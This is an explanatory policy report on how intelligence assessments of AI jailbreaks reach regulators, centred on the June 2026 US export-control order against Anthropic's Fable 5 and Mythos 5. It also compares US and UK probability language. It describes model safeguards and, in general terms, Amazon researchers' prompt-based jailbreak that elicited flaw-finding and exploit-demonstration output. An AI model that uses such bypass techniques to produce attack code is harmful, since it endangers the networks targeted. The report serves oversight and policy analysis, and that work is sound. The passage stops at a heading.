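# How intelligence agencies can tell regulators how serious an AI model's vulnerability is

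## Who assesses AI models and who acts on the assessments

An AI model vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone obtain output the model's safeguards should block, such as working code for breaking into a company's network. An intelligence agency that learns of one may have only hours to describe it to a regulator, meaning any public body that can restrict a model. The regulator uses that description to decide whether to leave the model alone, press the developer to fix the weakness, or force the model out of use. The problem became practical on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted two models made by Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report of a way around the safeguards.

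Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Both are frontier models under the definition adopted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which covers general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers combine several kinds of safeguard. They train the model to refuse harmful requests by showing it many examples and rewarding it for declining them. They add classifiers, usually smaller models that read each request or each answer and block anything in a forbidden category. Staff and software also monitor each account for patterns that don't show up in any single request, such as a customer collecting the pieces of an attack over a week, and close the account when they find one.

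Classifiers and monitoring work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers and sells access over the internet through an API. Anyone who has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, can run a copy without these safeguards.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards, and it is the most common kind of model vulnerability. Some jailbreaks unblock a single behavior, while universal jailbreaks unblock a whole class of behaviors. How serious a jailbreak is also depends on which safeguards it bypasses. A prompt that gets past the model's refusal training may still be caught by a classifier, and a prompt that gets past both may leave evidence that gets the user's account banned within the hour.

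Hacking poses a further difficulty, because a request to find the flaws in a program reads the same whether the program's owner or an attacker sends it. Developers have to decide which answers the model should withhold, and two honest testers can disagree about whether it should have withheld a given answer.

What an agency would have to establish can be illustrated with an ordinary software bug, such as a lock screen fault that lets someone who picks up a phone see its contents.

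- *Severity* is how much harm would follow if someone used the vulnerability: a thief who sees holiday photos does less damage than one who can open the banking app.
- *Generality* is how many tasks, targets and conditions the same technique works for: the fault may affect one handset with one unusual setting, or every phone the manufacturer sells.
- *Novelty* is what the vulnerability gives an attacker beyond what is already available: if any market stall sells a gadget that opens the same phones, the fault adds little.

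Novelty in this sense depends on whether the fault gives an attacker something new, not on whether the fault is newly discovered.

### From the finder to the developer

A tester at a cloud company might get a model to write working attack code against a common email server. The tester knows which version of the model was used, what the inputs and outputs were, and how many attempts it took. If the claim is passed on without these details, nobody who receives it can check it.

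Independent researchers also look for jailbreaks, whether for money, for reputation or out of public concern. Government testers find them when a developer shares a model before release. An intelligence agency may instead see a hostile group using a model in an attack and have to work out how the group did it. The agency then has evidence of real use, which the cloud company's tester lacks, but it may not have the prompt.

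Analysts at the agency turn the raw report into an assessment, a reasoned judgment about the threat. They need to know whether the result can be reproduced, whether anyone hostile has the technique, and what those people could do with other tools. They should also ask what the finder stands to gain. Amazon reportedly raised the alarm in June, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. Such ties do not make a finding wrong, and here they would seem to give Amazon a reason not to raise a false alarm, but an analyst would want the assessment to mention them.

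The assessment then goes to a political official, who needs to know how bad the flaw is, how sure the analysts are and how long a decision can wait. The regulator needs the same information, plus a fact that gives it legal grounds to act and some idea of whether a smaller measure would be enough. The developer needs the technique that triggers the flaw. Without it, engineers cannot reproduce, dispute or repair the failure, and their only option may be to switch the model off.

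Findings lose detail each time they are passed on. For example, "worked in three of forty attempts against one old program" can reach a cabinet secretary as "jailbroken". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarizes press reports that the June finding went from a US company to senior government officials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order that followed.

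### The bodies involved

The people who test AI models mostly work in different offices from those who can restrict them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, is part of the Department of War. It has the cyber expertise and secret sources, but no general power to take a commercial product off the market.

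The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the civilian body that tests AI models. On May 5, 2026, the administration announced voluntary agreements under which several leading developers give CAISI access to models before release, according to the consultancy EY. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes mandatory review, says Anthropic and OpenAI had offered their models for such testing since 2024. CAISI needs the developer's consent to test a model and cannot block a model.

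The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers US export controls, the rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to foreigners. A laboratory in the same department could check a reported jailbreak, and BIS could then act on it.

The National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy and advises the president, so the director would probably be among the first to read an urgent assessment. Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test frontier models by agreement with developers, try to break the models' safeguards and publish some of the results. The institute cannot restrict a model either, but an American regulator could use its findings as a second opinion from outside the US government.

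### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before Commerce acted against Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to build two things, including a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others.

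The other was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model in development counts as covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early. Government access lasts up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners, which may be well before the public gets it. The order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

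The order offers little help to a regulator who has received a jailbreak report. Its threshold is based on a model's capabilities, which don't show whether the model's safeguards are sound. It has no procedure for flaws found after release, and it doesn't name CAISI or BIS. It sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to validate vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs, but the wording covers software vulnerabilities and patches, and it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a software vulnerability.

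The NSA's double role has also drawn criticism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same director sets the classified standard and rules on which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have defense contracts and secure facilities and take no money from the developers. It concedes that adding another assessor would take more time. That delay seems acceptable when a developer is weeks from release, but harder to justify when a flawed model has already been released.

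### The is-informed letter

In June, Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports, effective immediately. The government does not publish these letters, whereas export controls normally work through published rules that the public can comment on before they take effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment that sell to China, often ahead of public restrictions.

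The rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A letter about exports can therefore cover technology that a developer shares with its own foreign employees.

The letter to Anthropic cites two grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a section of the export regulations that allows a license requirement where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "unacceptable". An assessment supporting the second ground would have to address who is likely to obtain the capability, which is a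 separate question from how badly the safeguards failed.

Whether the law extends this far is disputed. Commerce had long held that using software remotely, with no transfer of code or technology, is not an export, and three BIS advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 still state that position. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which probably would not have been needed if BIS already had that power. A Harvard Law Review essay concludes that Commerce probably could not have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, because the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that BIS rescinded in 2025.

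Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis to the worry about foreign intelligence services, but it calls a license requirement for every foreigner in the world unprecedented. By the end of June, one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the directive.

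### The framework in operation

The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized the voluntary framework. It did not disclose the document, the tests or the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. By then, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

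The best public evidence of how the system works predates the final document. On June 26 OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this de facto licensing, because every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Just Security had earlier argued that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit scheme that had no basis in statute. Both may be right, because when a developer complies with a request, there is no compulsory order for a court to strike down.

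Since October, a new body has stood above these arrangements. The president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day clock, and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force also told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

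In early December six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to deadlines for promises they had made in September. By December 31 each is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

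The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the agencies that would write an assessment and now also chairs the group that negotiates with the developers. His dual role matters to anyone who reads an assessment, because intelligence services usually try to keep their analysts at some distance from the policy their work informs.

### Bills before Congress

Three bills would write the government's power over frontier models into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

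| Bill | Who would test models | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Approval required before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft; Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, developer liability, possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

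Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing flaws discovered after a model's release. It would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, though most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. It would also put government staff where they could check a reported jailbreak themselves, whereas the regulator would depend more on outside testers under the other two bills.

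It is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. The FRONTIER Act had several Republican sponsors when Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the first version in July, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would write CAISI into law with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Unlike the three newer bills, it could displace state laws on frontier developers. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

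## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released the two models, but the company and the administration already mistrusted each other. In April Anthropic had announced an earlier version of Mythos, which can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack on its own. The company thought the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave selected organizations access to repair their own code, under a program called Project Glasswing. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the program grew from 12 launch partners to about 50 American companies, and then by a list of 111 organizations, many of them foreign, which the administration approved. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more.

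One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls when it learned of the access. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off access without any such threat. A Washington Post report, which Herrera and Nolan cite, said the episode damaged trust and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, which puts the agency's push before Amazon's finding.

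Anthropic was also in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, which followed a failed negotiation over military uses of its models. Officials deny that this dispute had anything to do with the June order.

### Release on June 9

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking, along with many that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these additional blocked requests a safety margin. The margin makes jailbreak reports harder to interpret, because a forbidden answer obtained from Fable 5 may be dangerous or may only fall within the margin.

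Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. A source close to the company made a weaker claim in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government had not objected. An administration official complained that Anthropic knew someone could jailbreak the model and distributed it anyway. Anthropic doesn't dispute that it knew, since it had said at launch that some jailbreaks were to be expected.

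### Amazon's finding

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 just after its release and wrote a report on a way around its safeguards. The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, who read a copy that Anthropic gave her. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the researchers used a series of prompts to get output that could help find flaws and write test scripts. With further steps, someone could turn those scripts into code that proves an attack works. The researchers tried this on publicly cataloged flaws and on programs in which they had planted flaws. The report discussed no new flaw in real software.

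Anthropic described the report twice, and its first description understated what the technique produced. On June 12 the company mentioned only the discovery of a few known, minor flaws. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, though it said every other model it tried could write the same demonstration.

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a far more alarming version from officials, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Axios also mentions at least five other companies, but says only that they called senior officials on June 11 and 12. Six independent discoveries of a complete bypass would be much stronger evidence than one report about known flaws, but Fox Business gives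 no test results to support the officials' claim.

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak promptly. The warning reached the government partly by accident, according to two sources familiar with Amazon whom Herrera and Nolan interviewed. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, brought up the jailbreak on Thursday, June 11, during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source for a competing version, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

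Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard the other models as national security threats because none had passed the bar that Mythos set.

### The calls and the letter of June 12

The two sides disagree about when Friday's conversations began. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat," and offered no details. Officials also claimed the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat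 and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick called Amodei at President Trump's direction, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Lutnick told Amodei that the problem needed a fast solution and that a letter imposing export controls was on its way. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m.

The 90-minute deadline seems to have applied to the government's earlier request. By the Anthropic source's timeline, it expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived. Some accounts, including The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order. Either way, Anthropic had only an afternoon to answer a claim about a flaw in its product, or at most a full working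 day if the official is right about the morning calls.

After reading the letter, Amodei called Lutnick back and said the order would in effect force the models offline. Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to the US official. The order barred access by foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available. Developers' automated work stopped partway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, some of them Chinese, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

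### The administration's account

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side under his own name the next day. He wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, saying the jailbreak wasn't serious, so the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety after years of telling everyone else that safety came first.

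Unnamed officials said they had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June 2 executive order, and that the company then failed to honor it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order against the models if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, but that the company instead dismissed the finding as isolated.

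There is a reasonable case for the order. Anthropic itself had said that the hacking skills of Mythos-class models made them too dangerous for the public, and only safeguards separated Fable 5 from such a model. An official who heard on Thursday night that someone had bypassed those safeguards could not easily tell how serious the bypass was. Anthropic assured the government that it was minor, but Anthropic was also selling the product. A pause of a few days might have looked like a modest request.

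Two parts of the account are weaker. Withdrawal was probably the only part of the demand that Anthropic could have met on June 12, because Fable 5 did not return with a classifier that blocked the technique until July 1. The complaint about the executive order is also hard to assess, because the voluntary framework that order called for did not yet exist.

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic replied the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The government's letter did not describe the security concern. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order, and it said other public models had the same abilities. More than 80 security executives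 and experts supported this point in an open letter.

Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow one. It had tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could monitor for attackers who succeeded. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute and on the basis of technical facts.

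Sources close to Anthropic added that the first call contained no details and that the company never refused to fix anything.

The government gave Anthropic "verbal evidence," but Amazon had already told the company about the jailbreak, and by Friday evening Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and a written report. Still, it had to guess that officials were relying on the same report, and it couldn't rebut evidence it hadn't seen. Anthropic's reassurance was also limited because Amazon's researchers had tested known and planted flaws, so their results could not show whether the same prompts would find unknown flaws in real software.

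The two sides may disagree about whether Amodei refused because they understood the same conversation differently. An executive who calls a flaw minor and leaves the product running while the argument continues may not consider that a refusal, but an official who wanted the product down by 2:30 probably would.

### Three reasons for one order

On the day of the order, an official said Commerce had acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Lutnick did not give that reason in his letter. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* points out that he mentioned neither cybersecurity nor Amazon.

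Lutnick's stated ground was the risk that the models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported from a copy of the letter. The essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also describes as odd his use of a rule about a fixed set of countries to restrict access for foreigners from everywhere.

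*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a third reason for the order, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter. This was the suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear how the White House knew, which group it was and how it got in. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls with the company. It is also unclear whether the group had anything to do with the Korean telecommunications company.

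A day later, Nolan wrote in a summary that the group had used the same jailbreak that Amazon found, but Albergotti's updated article does not make that connection. Nolan's version would be far more serious, because it would mean that a hostile group already had the technique.

These reasons need different evidence. A technical test can show how bad the jailbreak was, but not who is trying to get the models. Investigating a suspected intruder in the Mythos program requires account records, and the obvious remedy is to close the account.

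The order doesn't closely fit any of the three worries. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, while British hospitals, which the MP Al Carns said had been using Fable 5, would have lost the model. One possible explanation is that Commerce had a rule about foreign military intelligence but none about jailbreaks, so its lawyers may have based the letter on the power they had. If so, the stated ground doesn't show which worry mattered most.

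### Partial restoration and the end of the controls

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. By Tuesday, talks had stalled, and some officials were reportedly demanding guardrails that nobody could bypass. The US official who spoke to Axios said Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning. CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, and the company made more. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown went line by line with government specialists through how the models behave under stress.

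On June 26 Lutnick, citing significant progress, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of trusted American organizations. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if officials cared most about who had access. Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, although other agencies had already decided it could safely return.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had committed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose a license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm notes that Lutnick gave no criteria for doing so and no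 right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work than the old one did. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

### Who assessed the risk

Four members of the House, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on June 18 to ask what the factual basis was for finding an unacceptable risk, which technical evaluations supported that finding, and who had prepared the evaluations (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem before the order.

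Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, testified about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported on July 17. He said that no interagency review of the order took place and that the rules required none. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, which he attributed to the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that job belonged to CAISI.

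It remains unclear what CAISI had evaluated by June 12. Government testers could have measured the model's hacking abilities before its release without seeing Amazon's technique. Such a test might justify concern about the model spreading, but it would not show how much the jailbreak unlocked. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention, but the published account does not say when. Only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and Lutnick's letter. Agencies did examine the problem together after the models were offline, when the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, Treasury and the NSA joined the technical talks.

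Anthropic, an interested party, is the source for CAISI's reported praise of the safeguards. The company wrote on June 30 that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." That is hard to reconcile with the US official's statement that CAISI had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate, although safeguards can be strong overall and still fail against one technique. By mid-July, Spencer Fane's summary described the testing as independent, though Anthropic had not used that word.

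The NSA's full assessment is not public. According to press accounts, the agency sought controls before the launch, rejected the first repairs and was among the last to approve Fable 5's return. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* reports that Senator Mark Warner relayed a claim from the NSA's director about Mythos and classified systems. These accounts don't show how serious the agency thought the jailbreak was, or how sure it was of that judgment.

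### What each speaker specified

The table below lists the main statements on the public record and shows whether each covers severity, generality and novelty. It also shows whether the speaker indicated likelihood (how probable they thought a stated event or fact was) and confidence (how good they thought the evidence was). Several rows rely on second-hand reports, so the speakers may have been more specific in private.

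Anthropic addressed severity, generality and novelty in its first statement, and each answer supported its own position. No official in the table gave a probability for any harm. Sacks came closest to stating a level of confidence when he called the finder credible, but he was assessing the source rather than the finding.

| Speaker and audience | Claim | Severity | Generality | Novelty | Likelihood | Confidence |
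|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jassy to Bessent, June 11, per Herrera and Nolan | Amazon jailbroke Fable 5; all frontier models' hacking abilities are a concern | No | No | Partly: worry extends to rival models | No | No |
| Government to Anthropic, June 12, per an Anthropic source in Axios | The models are a "national security threat" | Label only | No | No | No | No |
| Lutnick to Amodei, June 12, in the letter seen by Reuters | Foreign military intelligence might use the models | No | No | No | "Unacceptable risk," no figure | No |
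| Anthropic to the public, June 12 | The jailbreak finds minor, known flaws that other models also find | Yes: minor | Yes: narrow | Yes: none | No | Partly: describes what it reviewed |
| Sacks to the public, June 13, per Nolan and Albergotti | A trusted partner found a jailbreak and Amodei refused to act | "Serious" | No | No | No | Partly: calls the finder credible |
| Unnamed person to Albergotti, June 13 | A China-linked group had access to Mythos | No | No | No | "Suspicions," no figure | No |
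| Officials to Fox Business, June | The workaround opened the model's full cyber abilities | Partly | Yes: full | No | No | No |
| Official to Axios, June | Other models fall short of the bar Mythos set | No | No | For the model, not the jailbreak | No | No |
| Anthropic to the public, June 30 | The technique gave access only to routine defensive work | Yes: low | Yes: one behavior | Yes: none, with comparison models named | No | Partly: describes its tests |
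| CAISI, as reported by Anthropic, June 30 | The old and new safeguards are extraordinarily strong | No | No | No | No | Partly: mentions testing |
| US official to Axios, July, on CAISI and the NSA | Anthropic's first changes were not good enough | No | No | No | No | No |
| Kessler to a House committee, July, per S&P Global | The order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model | No | No | No | No | No |

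## Likelihood and confidence in the rules for intelligence analysts

An NSA analyst who put the June warning into a formal assessment would have had to be more specific than the officials who spoke in public. The current version of Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), calls on analysts to state how likely something is and, separately, how well supported that judgment is.

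### Origin and scope of ICD 203

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and a 2002 estimate in which analysts wrongly concluded that Iraq had active weapons programs. The act requires reviews of finished intelligence that cover, among other things, whether analysts "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The first version of ICD 203 followed in June 2007, and the Director of National Intelligence signed its replacement on January 2, 2015.

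The directive binds only the intelligence agencies. These include the NSA but not CAISI, BIS or Amazon, so most of the people who passed on the June warning could phrase it as they liked.

The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine further "tradecraft" standards. Timeliness and completeness conflict when someone reports a jailbreak, because the regulator may act before the agency has the prompt, the test results and the account records. The directive allows for this by letting analysts apply the standards to suit a product's purpose and deadline.

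The nine tradecraft standards are general. The right-hand column below applies each of them to a jailbreak.

| Tradecraft standard | Applied to a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources | Did the analysts see the prompt and the output, or only hear about them? What does the finder stand to gain? |
| 2. Express and explain uncertainty | How likely is the harm, how good is the evidence, and what is missing? |
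| 3. Separate information from assumptions and judgments | "It wrote attack code for a test server" is information. "It would do the same against a hospital" is a judgment. |
| 4. Analyze alternatives | Perhaps the model was only doing routine defensive work |
| 5. Show relevance and implications | What could happen before the developer repairs the flaw? |
| 6. Argue clearly and logically | The main judgment comes first |
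| 7. Explain change or consistency | Did the agency earlier judge these safeguards sound? If so, what changed? |
| 8. Make accurate judgments | The claim is specific enough, with a date, to turn out right or wrong |
| 9. Use visuals where they help | Perhaps a chart of success rates by target |

Reviewers score products on these standards, mostly from poor (0) to excellent (3). Tim van Gelder, whose research group studied the scoring method, found that individual raters agreed poorly with one another, but that three raters' combined scores were reasonably reliable. Some raters also thought the method encouraged box-ticking. A reviewer can check that a report separates assumptions from evidence without asking whether it found the right assumptions. A regulator should therefore treat correct vocabulary as a sign that the analyst followed the form, not necessarily that the analyst reasoned well.

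ODNI has amended its directive, *Analytic Standards*, twice since 2015, but the probability table and the rule on confidence levels have not changed. One amendment, which carries out a memorandum of August 2022, strengthened the independence of the ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or politicization. The other requires annual training. The latest revision appears to be the one from June 2023.

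ODNI's official index, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still listed ICD 203 in April 2026, but with a notice that all such policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". Congress has meanwhile reinforced the standards through the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which makes the annual training a separate course that must cover how to report bias and politicization. The act also requires the NSA and four other agencies to survey their analysts about both problems at least once a year for two years.

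### Probability words in the United States and Britain

ICD 203 divides likelihood into seven percentage ranges and gives analysts two sets of terms for them. An analyst has to pick one set, and a product that mixes them needs a disclaimer. The ranges run from 1% to 99%, so neither set has a term for certainty.

Britain's own scale, the probability yardstick, comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official responsible for analytic standards across the government. Like the American scale, it has seven steps, but the steps don't match the American ones.

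| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| No separate term | | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | No separate term | |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
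| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The two scales nearly agree above 55% and differ most on "unlikely". Suppose analysts in both countries put the chance that a hostile group has a certain jailbreak at 42%. The Americans would call this "unlikely" and the British "a realistic possibility", so a minister or cabinet secretary who read both reports might think the allies disagreed. A British official who reads "unlikely" in an American report will probably take it to mean about 30%, when the Americans may mean 44%.

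The British ranges have gaps between them, so no term covers a judgment of 22% or 52%. The American ranges share endpoints, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Neither problem matters much if the analyst also gives the number, which seems better anyway because readers attach their own numbers to these words.

The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, used the yardstick in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient and shorten the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack, which had already fallen to days. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, on the stated assumption that defenses lagged or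 did not change. It judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027.

A reader can use the yardstick to turn that last judgment into a probability of 25–35% and later check it against what happened. Less than a year after the judgment, Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, which can do much of what the Centre had called unlikely. This one case doesn't show that the estimate was bad, because things with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

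The assessment was a forecast about a whole field over two years. A regulator with a jailbreak report has to decide whether one technique, on one model, justifies taking that model away from its users immediately, and "AI will almost certainly help attackers" is too broad to guide that decision.

### Confidence and the same-sentence rule

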